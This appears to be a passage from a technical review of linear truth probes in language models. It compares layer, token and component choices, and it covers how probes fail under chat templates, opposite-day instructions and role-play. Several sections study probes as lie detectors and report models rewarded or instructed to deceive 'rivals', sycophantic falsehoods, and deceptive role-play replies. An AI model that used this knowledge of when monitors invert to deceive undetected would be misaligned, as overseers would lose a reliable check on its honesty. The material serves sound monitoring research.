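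Poulis and colleagues tested which part of the prompt mattered. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference to the directions. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" brought them back close to those for bare statements. Replacing the question with an irrelevant phrase, "Green table running bright", while keeping "Answer:", also changed the directions, though by less, and did not improve transfer. The effect therefore seems to depend on both a request for a judgement and a cue to give it.

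Transfer may be better because the model has begun to classify the statement as correct or incorrect by the time it reaches "Answer:", and the probe detects that classification. A classification of "correct" could look much the same for a sum and for a fact about a city. But the probe would then tend to repeat the model's mistakes, which is also the concern with Du and colleagues' prompts. The controls don't distinguish such a classification from a more general representation of truth, and Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers.

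They used four models, all instruction-tuned, because tuned models are more likely to follow the request. We therefore don't know whether base models would react the same way. Still, comparing a base model reading bare text with a chat model answering a question would mix the effect of tuning with the effect of wording, which is large by itself.

### A falsehood followed by small talk

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested probes on conversations in which the assistant says something true or false. They turned 5,202 labelled statements into three types of short conversation that end with the statement, then made longer versions in which unrelated conversation follows it. They wrote the replies in advance. They use "lie" for any falsehood, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

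Their probes read the last token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on single statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead did not help, so the switch from plain text to dialogue does not explain the failure. More likely, the last token of a polite exchange about something else contains little information about an earlier falsehood.

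To test this, they ended every training and test conversation with the same request to consider whether it contained a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly for all three types. A request to count the letters in the conversation also helped, though consistently less. Some of the benefit evidently comes from giving every conversation the same ending, and the rest from asking about lies. However, accuracy fell slightly on some transfers between short conversations.

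These results concern only the direction of the probe. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation separately for each conversation format and each topic, which removes any overall shift in the scores. A monitor that sees one conversation at a time has no such average to subtract so, as they point out, it would need another way to set the threshold. They did not test base models, and the activation at a base model's last token might also fail to reflect an earlier falsehood.

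### Opposite day

Changing what the model is supposed to say is a harsher test than changing the format. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemma 3 27B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and filtered them by hand. They gave Gemma each question with both possible answers. A logistic-regression probe predicted whether the answer was factual from the activation at "Yes" or "No".

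Lampinen and colleagues found that the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones when nothing else was in the context. The separation became much weaker when they told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. After two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers above true ones.

The probe may have been tracking which answer the model considers appropriate. Post-training rewards chat models for answering factually, so in ordinary conversation the appropriate answer is nearly always the true one. In a game of opposite day, the appropriate answer is false, so a probe that tracks appropriateness labels false answers as true and true ones as false.

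To fix this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data in their remaining experiments, keeping the labels factually correct. They then replayed longer conversations to the model. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe remained fairly stable on general science questions but reversed on questions about the subject of each conversation.

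Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because the labels for consciousness are open to dispute. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the result was similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on the target conversations, which should have favoured the probe. Training the probe on one situation in which the expected answer is false therefore didn't prepare it for others.

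### Aliasing: one set of labels, two possible meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity in a game simple enough to work through exactly. A system prompt gives the model a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. It answers with one letter, and the code linking letters to values changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter means 1.

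| User | True value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. The true value and the prescribed answer are the same in every conversation. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore have the same training data and labels, so they would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". Testing on more conversations with allies can't show which of the two the probe detects.

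With rivals, the label for truth is the opposite of the label for the prescribed answer. Suppose the probe scores two conversations labeled 1 for truth at −2 and 1, and two labeled 0 at 0 and 3. Of the four pairs with one conversation from each group, the probe ranks only one correctly, so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. The labels for the prescribed answer are reversed, so the same scores rank the other three pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.75. The two values always add up to one. An AUROC far below 0.5 for truth therefore means a high AUROC for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that information about truth has been lost or hidden in the model.

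Jayabahu trained some models to play the game by reinforcement learning and only instructed others to deceive rivals. He then compared two sets of probes, one trained only on conversations with allies and the other on conversations with both allies and rivals. Both used the true value as the label. These are their AUROCs for truth at the final layer, on held-out conversations with rivals.

| Model and method | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
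|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the probe trained on allies ranks nearly all conversations with rivals backwards. The Mistral model gave every rival the same value instead of learning to reverse it. That value was false about half the time, but the model's probe still followed the truth. So aliasing makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. In the models where the final-layer probe reversed, a probe trained on allies at some earlier layer was still perfect.

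Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recover the true value in every case, but Jayabahu is cautious about why. These probes had about twice as many training examples, and he didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The system prompt also states the value, so the probes may be reading that copy.

In a harder version, the model had to compare two quantities to work out the value. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 of the instructed Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model he tested reliably deceived rivals in this version.

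The game also shows a risk in training a new probe for every condition. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals, leaving its weights unchanged. New probes, each trained on conversations with allies under one variant, had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single frozen probe, trained under a separate reference instruction, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one variant, both the new and the frozen probe classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

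The frozen probe shows that a direction separating true from false values remained, although the activations differed somewhat between prompts. A researcher with only the new probes might have concluded that the wording of the prompt reverses the model's representation of truth. But frozen probes aren't always better. When Jayabahu moved some of his frozen probes from the stated value to the value the model had to work out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one Gemma model, although new probes could still reach 1.000.

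### A new encoding, or a correlate that came apart?

The sycophancy results from Ying and colleagues have two possible explanations. Post-training may change how the model encodes truth, so that falsehoods told to please a user lie along a different direction from ordinary falsehoods. Or the factual probes may detect something that correlates with truth in their training data but not in the sycophancy test.

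The second reading explains more of their results. In their factual training data, the user asks for a fact, so the true reply is also the expected one. The labels are therefore ambiguous in the same way as in Jayabahu's conversations with allies. A probe that detects whether a reply is what the user wants would be close to chance on sycophancy, because the model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair. On the dishonest persona, a probe that tracks some mixture of truth and expectation could score anywhere between 0 and 1, and the observed score was 0.55.

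It could also explain the gap between base and chat models. A base model has had no training in what an assistant should say, so a factual probe might pick up less of this signal and rely more on truth. But this is an inference from several experiments. Jayabahu explicitly doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers report, and his game is far simpler than a science question from a confident expert.

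Research on deception gives some independent support. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* finds that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put much of their weight on surface features of the training data. Other directions in the same activations capture the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly and transfer better. Another language model helped identify these directions from the examples that activated them most and least. Restricting the probe to them closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and one trained on the target data in an insider-trading test, but only 25% in a test of deliberate underperformance.

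Base models probably have confounds too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learns to separate true from false statements because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. A direction learned this way might reflect how reliable the surrounding text is, as well as whether a particular sentence is true. Tuning could then change which contexts count as reliable without creating a new representation of truth.

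The first reading still can't be ruled out. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on sycophantic answers, so its success doesn't show that a better factual probe would have detected them. A stronger test would train a probe on factual data that contains no sycophancy but in which the expected reply is sometimes false, then run the same sycophantic answers through a base model and its chat version. If the gap between the two models disappeared, the original probes had probably been tracking which reply was expected. If the gap remained, a change in how the model encodes truth would be more likely. Applying the base model's probe unchanged to the chat model would then show whether the old direction still worked.

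Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that even this probe could fail in other conversations. Its training included opposite-day examples, in which the expected answer differed from the true one, yet the probe still reversed after the conversation about chakras. Perhaps it had learned to discount only the opposite-day kind of instruction. Or the model may represent a role's claims as true while playing that role. A probe could then read the model's representation correctly and still be wrong about the facts.

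## Which layer and token should the probe read, and does the choice carry over?

A probe can fail on a model that represents truth clearly because it reads the wrong layer or the wrong token. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain city statements classifies other plain statements almost perfectly but ranks negated ones in almost the reverse of the correct order. At layer 25, a probe trained on the same statements handles both kinds well. Anyone who moves to a new model has to decide whether to reuse the old layer and token or search again. For short factual statements, researchers chose layers at a similar relative depth in several Llama models, a little over a third of the way through, but that depth can be a poor choice for other material or another model family.

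### Three ways to choose a layer

Activation patching, which Du and colleagues call causal tracing, measures where an activation affects the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark did it in four steps:

1. They wrote a prompt with two labelled city statements, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and the words "This statement is:".
2. They made the last statement true by replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto", ran the model, and saved the activation at every token and layer.
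3. They ran the model on the false version but swapped in one saved activation at its own token and layer, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. They recorded the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", then repeated the run for every other token and layer.

In Llama-2-13B, swapping activations at the city name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt changed the model's answer. The activations at the end of the prompt decode directly into words such as "true", so they hold the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the activations at the end of the statement represent its truth, so they read the deepest one where a swap changed the answer, at layer 15.

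The tokens before the city name are the same in both prompts, so swapping their activations would change nothing. That leaves about ten tokens and 40 layers, or about 400 runs for one pair of statements. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes patching every part of a model as computationally expensive. The results also need interpretation, because swapping the activation at "Chicago" changes the answer by changing the city, which doesn't mean that this activation represents truth. The prompt also asks for a verdict, whereas the probes later read bare statements.

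A cheaper method compares how far apart true and false statements lie with how widely each group scatters. Poulis and colleagues write this ratio as

R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false),

where μ_true and μ_false are the class means at one layer, μ is the overall mean and the squared distances are averages over all the numbers in the activation. The researcher picks the layer with the highest R. This needs labelled statements but no probes, and a single run per statement yields the activations at every layer. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, chose its layers this way. Computing activations for about 45,000 statements on an 8B model took under two hours on one graphics card.

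The ratio can favour the wrong layer because it counts scatter that a probe would ignore. Suppose that each activation has two numbers and that at both of two layers the true statements centre on (1, 0) and the false ones on (−1, 0):

- At layer A, the first number has a variance of 0.01 within each class and the second a variance of 9. R is 1 / 9.01, or about 0.11.
- At layer B, both numbers have a variance of 1. R is 1 / 2, or 0.5.

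The ratio selects layer B, where a linear probe has an AUROC of about 0.92, even though a probe at layer A that reads only the first number would make almost no errors. Something similar occurs in real activations. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance for plain city statements but only 1% for one-step sums, yet a probe still classifies the sums well.

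The third method trains a probe at each layer on one kind of material and tests it on another. Ying and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with their five kinds of truth. They scanned every fifth layer and kept the five with the best average AUROC across domains. They then compared probe types and ways of combining tokens at those layers, and chose layer 33. With 16 layers, five datasets and five-fold cross-validation, the scan alone requires training about 400 probes. Each probe takes little compute to train, but the method needs several labelled datasets.

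This method measures what a researcher usually wants to know, but only for the domains tested. Probes at layer 33 did well on all five kinds of truth but still failed on sycophantic answers. The domains can also share a flaw. Ying and colleagues had a language model turn true claims into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", so a layer where probes pick up that word could score well in several domains at once. They also report transfer results on the five datasets they used to choose the layer, which makes those results slightly optimistic.

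Patching and the variance ratio pick out similar layers on similar data. Du and colleagues used patching to choose layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 in Mistral-7B, and the variance ratio gives layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 13 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. For Llama-2-13B, patching gives layer 15 in the base model and the ratio gives layer 14 in the chat model. This agreement is reassuring for short, templated statements but doesn't extend to other material.

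### What changes between layer 4 and layer 25

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on held-out plain statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Testing only on plain statements would have given no reason to prefer layer 25 to layer 5.

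For arithmetic, and for statements about how many of five or six cities lie in a given country, probes did well only in much deeper layers, if at all. Results for statements that count only two cities were similar to those for simple facts. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on one-step sums had an AUROC of about 0.65. One possible explanation is that the model can retrieve a city's location early but needs more layers to work out a sum.

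When the prompt asked the model whether a statement was correct, some of the probes began to work at a later layer, most clearly for the statements about two cities. In some cases, asking the question also lowered the best score the probe reached at any layer.

Poulis and colleagues also compared the directions of probes trained at different layers. For simple facts, probes from early layers had quite different directions, while those from late layers had similar ones. A probe trained at layer 6 could therefore fail if applied unchanged at layer 9 of the same model. Moving a probe between two late layers is less risky.

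They repeated the experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, which have 28, 26 and 42 layers. In all three, probes transferred well among plain, negated and combined city statements and poorly to the counting tasks. This supports the division between retrieving facts and computing with them, but it doesn't establish that inversion on negated statements ends at the same relative depth in every model.

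### The general and the polarity-dependent direction

*Truth is Universal* offers a way to describe the inversion exactly. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the mean activation for the statement's dataset. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction t_P reverses with negation: among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, while among negated statements the false ones do. Ordinary least squares estimates both directions from labelled examples.

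The formula gives four cases:

| Statement | Difference from the dataset's mean |
|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | t_G + t_P |
| Affirmative, false | −t_G − t_P |
| Negated, true | t_G − t_P |
| Negated, false | −t_G + t_P |

A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction 2(t_G + t_P). When it is applied to negated statements, the true ones score higher than the false ones by

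2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe works if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gives inverted predictions if t_P is longer. This generalizes the earlier example with truth and association.

Poulis and colleagues measured how the two directions change with depth. They first removed variation unrelated to truth by centring each dataset and averaging its true and false statements. The table shows the share of the remaining variance that each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

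| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, the general direction explains a larger share of the variance than the polarity-dependent direction, which has begun to fade. These shares are roughly proportional to |t_G|² and |t_P|², so the formula predicts inversion at layer 7, no separation at layer 12 and success deeper in the model. The probe results fit that pattern well.

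Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. They found the same structure in models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and called it universal. Poulis and colleagues argue that the structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues' method of selecting layers may explain why it appeared in every model. If t_G is the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-dependent one, the class means differ by 2(t_G + t_P) within an affirmative dataset and by 2(t_G − t_P) within a negated one. A variance ratio averaged over both types of dataset therefore grows with the strength of either direction and doesn't distinguish them. Selecting layers by this ratio could pick one where both directions are strong in each model, even if t_P fades a few layers later.

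Layer 12 still works when the training data includes both kinds of statement. In that case, t_G alone separated true from false statements there with an AUROC of 0.98, and it also transferred to statements joined with "and" or "or" and to German translations. The best layer therefore depends on the training data, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements needs a deeper layer than one trained on both kinds.

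Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD, from these directions. It finds t_G, trains a second direction to separate affirmative from negated statements, and fits a logistic regression to each activation's position along both. The second direction lets the threshold differ between affirmative and negated statements. On held-out topics, TTPD was no more accurate than ordinary logistic regression (93.9% versus 94.6%).

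TTPD did better on replies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Of 208 replies, one author judged 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful. TTPD classified 94% of these correctly, the mass-mean probe 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. Most of TTPD's errors came from the threshold, since its direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. Many of the honest replies came from scenarios with no incentive to lie, so a probe could do well by detecting the incentive. TTPD was right 82% of the time on honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, but there were only six.

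### Predicting a layer from relative depth

Absolute layer numbers don't carry over between models of different depths, since a 32-layer model has no layer 33. Relative depth is the obvious alternative. The table lists the layers several groups chose and the method each used.

| Model | Layers | Chosen layer | Relative depth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 | 0.38 | Patching |
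| Llama-2-13B-chat | 40 | 14 | 0.35 | Variance ratio |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 12 | 0.38 | Variance ratio |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 33 | 0.41 | Transfer between domains |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32 | 13 | 0.41 | Variance ratio |
| Llama-2-7b | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | Accuracy on held-out topics |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 28 | 16 | 0.57 | Variance ratio |
| OPT-6.7b | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | Accuracy on held-out topics |

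In a new model with 48 layers, the relative depth used for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct would put the probe at layer 0.375 × 48 = 18. The relative depth used for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would put it at 0.4125 × 48 = 19.8, or about layer 20. These estimates are within two layers of each other, although the three models differ greatly in size and three research groups chose the layers by three methods.

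The other rows make the prediction much less certain. The selected layer is 27 for Gemma-7B-Instruct and 30 for OPT-6.7b. Differences in method may explain some of this variation, but even with the variance ratio alone, relative depth ranges from 0.35 to 0.57. What the probe detects also matters, since Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests read deeper layers than most of these truth probes.

Even within one model, the depth depends on the material. Scaling the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 48 layers gives three different answers:

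- Layer 12 corresponds to layer 18. That is the point where the two truth directions are equally strong, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements would probably be near chance on negated ones.
- Layer 16, where the general direction is stronger, corresponds to layer 24.
- Layer 25, where probes for one-step sums work well, corresponds to layer 37 or 38.

A sensible search would therefore start around layers 18 to 20 but test a much wider range, with negated statements in the test data. Saving one token per statement for 5,000 statements takes only about 2.5 gigabytes across all 48 layers, if each activation has 5,120 numbers stored in two bytes each. Saving every token of a 100-token reply would take a hundred times as much, which is one reason to skip layers.

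The choice of layer seems to carry over better between a base model and its chat version. Ying and colleagues compared pairs from the Llama and Qwen families and found the same best layer in both members of every pair. They scanned only every fifth layer of the 70B models and every second layer of the 14B ones, so they could have missed small shifts. After the best layer, performance fell more sharply in the base models. A comparison at a late layer would therefore make the chat version look better even if the two were equally good at their best layer.

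### Four places to read

The choice of token matters as well as the layer. Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, for example grouping all statements ending in "China" together. Using a full stop largely removes this variation because it is the same token in every statement.

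Punctuation doesn't play the same role in every model, though. In the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models, patching suggested that the punctuation mark carries information about the whole statement. In the 70B model, patching suggested this for city statements but not for Spanish translations. Yet probes trained on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the translations correctly from the 70B model's activations at the punctuation mark. The probes could read the information there, although patching gave no sign that the model's answer relied on it. A probe at such a position can work for monitoring, but changing that one activation might not steer the model.

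Bürger and colleagues read the last token for both statements and replies. They stopped each reply at its first full stop or exclamation mark, which keeps the token comparable but loses anything the model would have written afterwards.

Another option is the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Jayabahu used it in his game with allies and rivals, where depth had the opposite effect from the one it had on negated statements. Probes trained only on allies could be perfect at an earlier layer and inverted at the last layer. Patching suggests this happens because late-layer activations at the end of a prompt hold the answer the model is about to give. Reading a deeper layer at this position may therefore make a probe track the model's answer more and the truth less.

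A probe that judges a model's own answer can read the exact answer token. If the model replies, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland from Sydney," the exact answer is "Canberra", and the probe reads its last token. The activation at the full stop may also reflect the claim about Sydney. *Not One Belief* summarises research that found the strongest signal in exact answer tokens, and Lampinen and colleagues used a simple version of this method when they probed at "Yes" or "No".

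A yes-or-no answer is easy to locate, but finding the answer in a free-form reply may require a second model, and some replies contain several answers or none. The rule of reading the answer token carries over to a new model because it depends on content rather than position. Its details may not carry over, since one model may treat "Canberra" as a single token and another may split it into three.

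Ying and colleagues avoided the search by averaging the activations over all tokens of the reply. They also tried training on the last token alone and on every token separately, and averaging gave the best transfer between domains. A simple calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose a reply has n tokens, of which k carry a truth signal of size s, and every token has independent noise with a spread of 1. A probe on one informative token has a separation of s. Averaging shrinks the signal to ks/n and the noise to 1/√n, so the separation becomes ks/√n. Averaging is better when k is greater than √n:

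- With 6 informative tokens in a 12-token reply, the separation is 6s/√12, or 1.73s.
- With 6 informative tokens in a 120-token reply, it is 6s/√120, or 0.55s.

Noise in neighbouring tokens is not really independent, so averaging probably helps less than this. Still, it suits one-sentence facts like those of Ying and colleagues better than it suits long replies with a single false claim.

### Why "the last token" changes with the chat template

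A chat template adds markers after the user's text, so a rule such as "read the last token" can select a quite different token in a chat model. For example, the statement "The city of Paris is in France." could be given as raw text or as a user's message in either of two simplified templates. The short template adds two tokens after the statement, one that closes the user's turn and one that opens the assistant's. The long template adds five: a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break.

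| Position | Raw text | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | full stop | marker that opens the assistant's turn | line break |
| Third from last | "in" | full stop | "assistant" |
| Sixth from last | "of" | "is" | full stop |

The full stop is not at the same distance from the end in all three formats. A probe trained at the full stop of raw text would, at the same distance from the end in the long template, read a line break just before the model's reply. If it failed, the cause could be the different token and not instruction tuning. Du and colleagues read different tokens in the Llama base and instruct models, so their refusal experiments have a related ambiguity.

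The remedy is to define the position by content, such as the punctuation mark that ends the statement, and to locate that token in each format. Markers that come after this token can't affect its activation, but markers and system instructions that come before it can. The base model may have had little or no training on the markers, so giving both models the same template doesn't make the comparison entirely fair.

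Whether a template disrupts a probe also depends on the layer. The raw-text probe in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* still worked inside a chat template at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but not at layers 24 to 30. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 for the same model, only three layers deeper than that range. They trained and tested inside a chat format, so their choice may be right for their purpose. A researcher who trains on raw text but plans to monitor conversations should choose the layer by testing on statements inside the template.

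## Should the probe read the residual stream, attention heads or MLP outputs, and does architecture matter?

A probe can read the residual stream, the outputs of attention heads, or the output of the MLP block. Most of the truth probes described so far read the residual stream. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, got higher accuracy from attention heads, while Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, found the residual stream best in almost all of 16 models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Huq and colleagues tested summaries of how heads spread their attention, which contain much less information than the heads' outputs. The residual stream is therefore a reasonable default for a new model, although a probe that combines several heads or layers may do somewhat better.

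### Attention weights and head outputs

At token i, an attention head computes a weighted average

o = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The sum runs over token i and all earlier tokens. The attention weights pᵢⱼ are positive numbers that add up to 1, and vⱼ is a vector that the head computes from the activation at token j. The head output is the resulting vector o. The layer then updates the residual stream x in two steps:

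x′ = x + W₁o₁ + … + W_H o_H, and x″ = x′ + m(x′).

Each matrix W converts one head's output to the length of the residual stream, and together these matrices form the output projection. m is the MLP block, here including the rescaling of its input. Most papers call the final vector x″ the hidden state.

| Component | What it contains | Numbers per token in one layer of Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
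| Residual stream | everything the model has added so far | 4,096 |
| Head output | what one head collects from the text so far | 128 |
| MLP output | what the MLP block adds at this layer | 4,096 |
| Attention weights | how much one head draws on each token | one per token so far, for each head |

Papers use "attention features" for both head outputs and attention weights. If a head gives two tokens the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head output is (0.8, 0.2). If the first vector changes to (−1, 0), the output becomes (−0.8, 0.2) but the weights stay the same, so a probe on head outputs could detect a change that a probe on attention weights would miss.

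Most detectors that use attention weights reduce them to a few summaries. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) defines several, including the largest weight and the effective support, 1 / Σp², which is roughly the number of tokens the head draws on. In the example, the largest weight is 0.8 and the effective support is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. Both summaries are the same before and after the change.

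A probe on individual head outputs can also pick up a signal that is harder to read from the residual stream. Suppose head A writes 1 on average for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1, while head B writes unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 3. If both write along the same direction, the residual stream contains only their sum. The separation between the classes then drops from 2 standard deviations to 2 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.63, and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.67. The drop is probably smaller in a real model, because a space of 4,096 dimensions lets heads write in different directions. The residual stream has the advantage of including what earlier layers wrote.

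### Heads chosen with 41 datasets

Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote *Cognitive Dissonance*) wanted to know whether one linear probe could separate correct from incorrect answers across many tasks. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing sentences. The model read answers that the researchers supplied, and for many datasets GPT-4-turbo had written the incorrect ones.

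They chose the heads in four steps:

1. They trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, using the combined training data.
2. They measured each probe's accuracy on validation data from each of the 41 datasets.
3. For each dataset, they kept the most accurate heads, usually just one or two.
4. They joined the outputs of all the selected heads and trained the final probe on them.

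On the eight new datasets, logistic regression reached 69.2% accuracy and the mass-mean probe 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model directly. Logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reached 54.4% on the same datasets. More varied training data therefore added about 15 points.

The choice of component mattered less. Probes on head outputs beat probes on the residual stream by at least three points, whatever the number of training datasets. Part of this gain may come from combining heads from different layers. Two heads for each of 41 datasets could give the probe up to 82 × 128 = 10,496 numbers, whereas the residual stream at one layer has 4,096. The comparison isolates the effect of the component only if the residual-stream probe can also combine layers.

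### Whether retrieved documents contain the answer

Huq and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and gives them to a language model along with a question. Their probe predicts whether the documents contain one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. They made three versions of each of 2,391 questions, gave each version five documents, and replaced real names with invented ones so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

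They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. At every layer, they trained one logistic-regression probe on the residual stream, another on the MLP output and a third on seven summaries of the attention weights. These included the weights' entropy and how well the weights matched the search engine's ranking of the documents. The best probe on residual-stream or MLP features was right 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a classifier that used only word counts from the question and documents was right 36% of the time.

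In almost every model, the residual stream gave the best results, followed by MLP outputs and then attention weights. The residual stream and MLP outputs were close in the three models for which Huq and colleagues tried combining layers. The table gives accuracy on validation data, and its first row uses whichever of these two components did better.

| Features | Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | OLMo-2-1B base |
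|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Residual stream, three best layers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| MLP outputs, three best layers | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Residual stream, all layers | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| MLP outputs, all layers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With the same number of layers, the two components differ by at most two points, and neither is consistently better. Reading three layers adds seven or eight points in the small base model, far more than switching components does, but almost nothing in the two larger models. This supports the idea that part of Liu and colleagues' gain came from combining locations, although it doesn't show how much.

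The best component for probing differed from the best one for steering. When Huq and colleagues added directions to the activations to make models refuse or report a conflict, most of the improvement came from changing MLP outputs.

They also applied their probes without retraining to RAGTruth, a set of more natural examples. Accuracy in four models was 84% to 92%, but the F1 score averaged across classes was only 0.63 to 0.65. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of real cases found, so the probes must have done poorly on at least one class.

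### Target, size or definition?

The two sets of results rank different components, and only the residual stream appears in both.

| Component | Correctness of answers | Retrieval decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | first | not tested |
| Residual stream | second | first in almost all models |
| MLP outputs | not compared | second |
| Summaries of attention weights | not compared | third |

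A single order, with head outputs first and attention weights last, would fit both columns. Model size can't explain the apparent conflict. Huq and colleagues found much the same ranking in models from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, and the 7B model that Liu and colleagues mainly used is within that range.

How the feature is defined matters. Volodichev and colleagues compared two ways of summarising attention weights in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read documents, a question and another model's answer, and a logistic-regression probe predicted whether the documents supported the answer.

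The first summary consists of seven numbers, such as the largest weight and the effective support, computed from between one and 32 heads. The second measures how much attention the answer tokens give to the few tokens that receive the most, for every head in every layer, and compresses these values to 64 numbers. The residual-stream features are also 64 numbers, compressed from one middle layer.

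The table gives the AUROC for the 4B model on three datasets. The last row is for a classifier that uses only the words of the answer, not the documents or the model's activations.

| Features | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, seven numbers | 0.838 | 0.652 | 0.666 |
| Attention weights, every head | 0.872 | 0.871 | 0.801 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 0.869 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
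| Every head and residual stream | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 |
| Wording of the answer | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |

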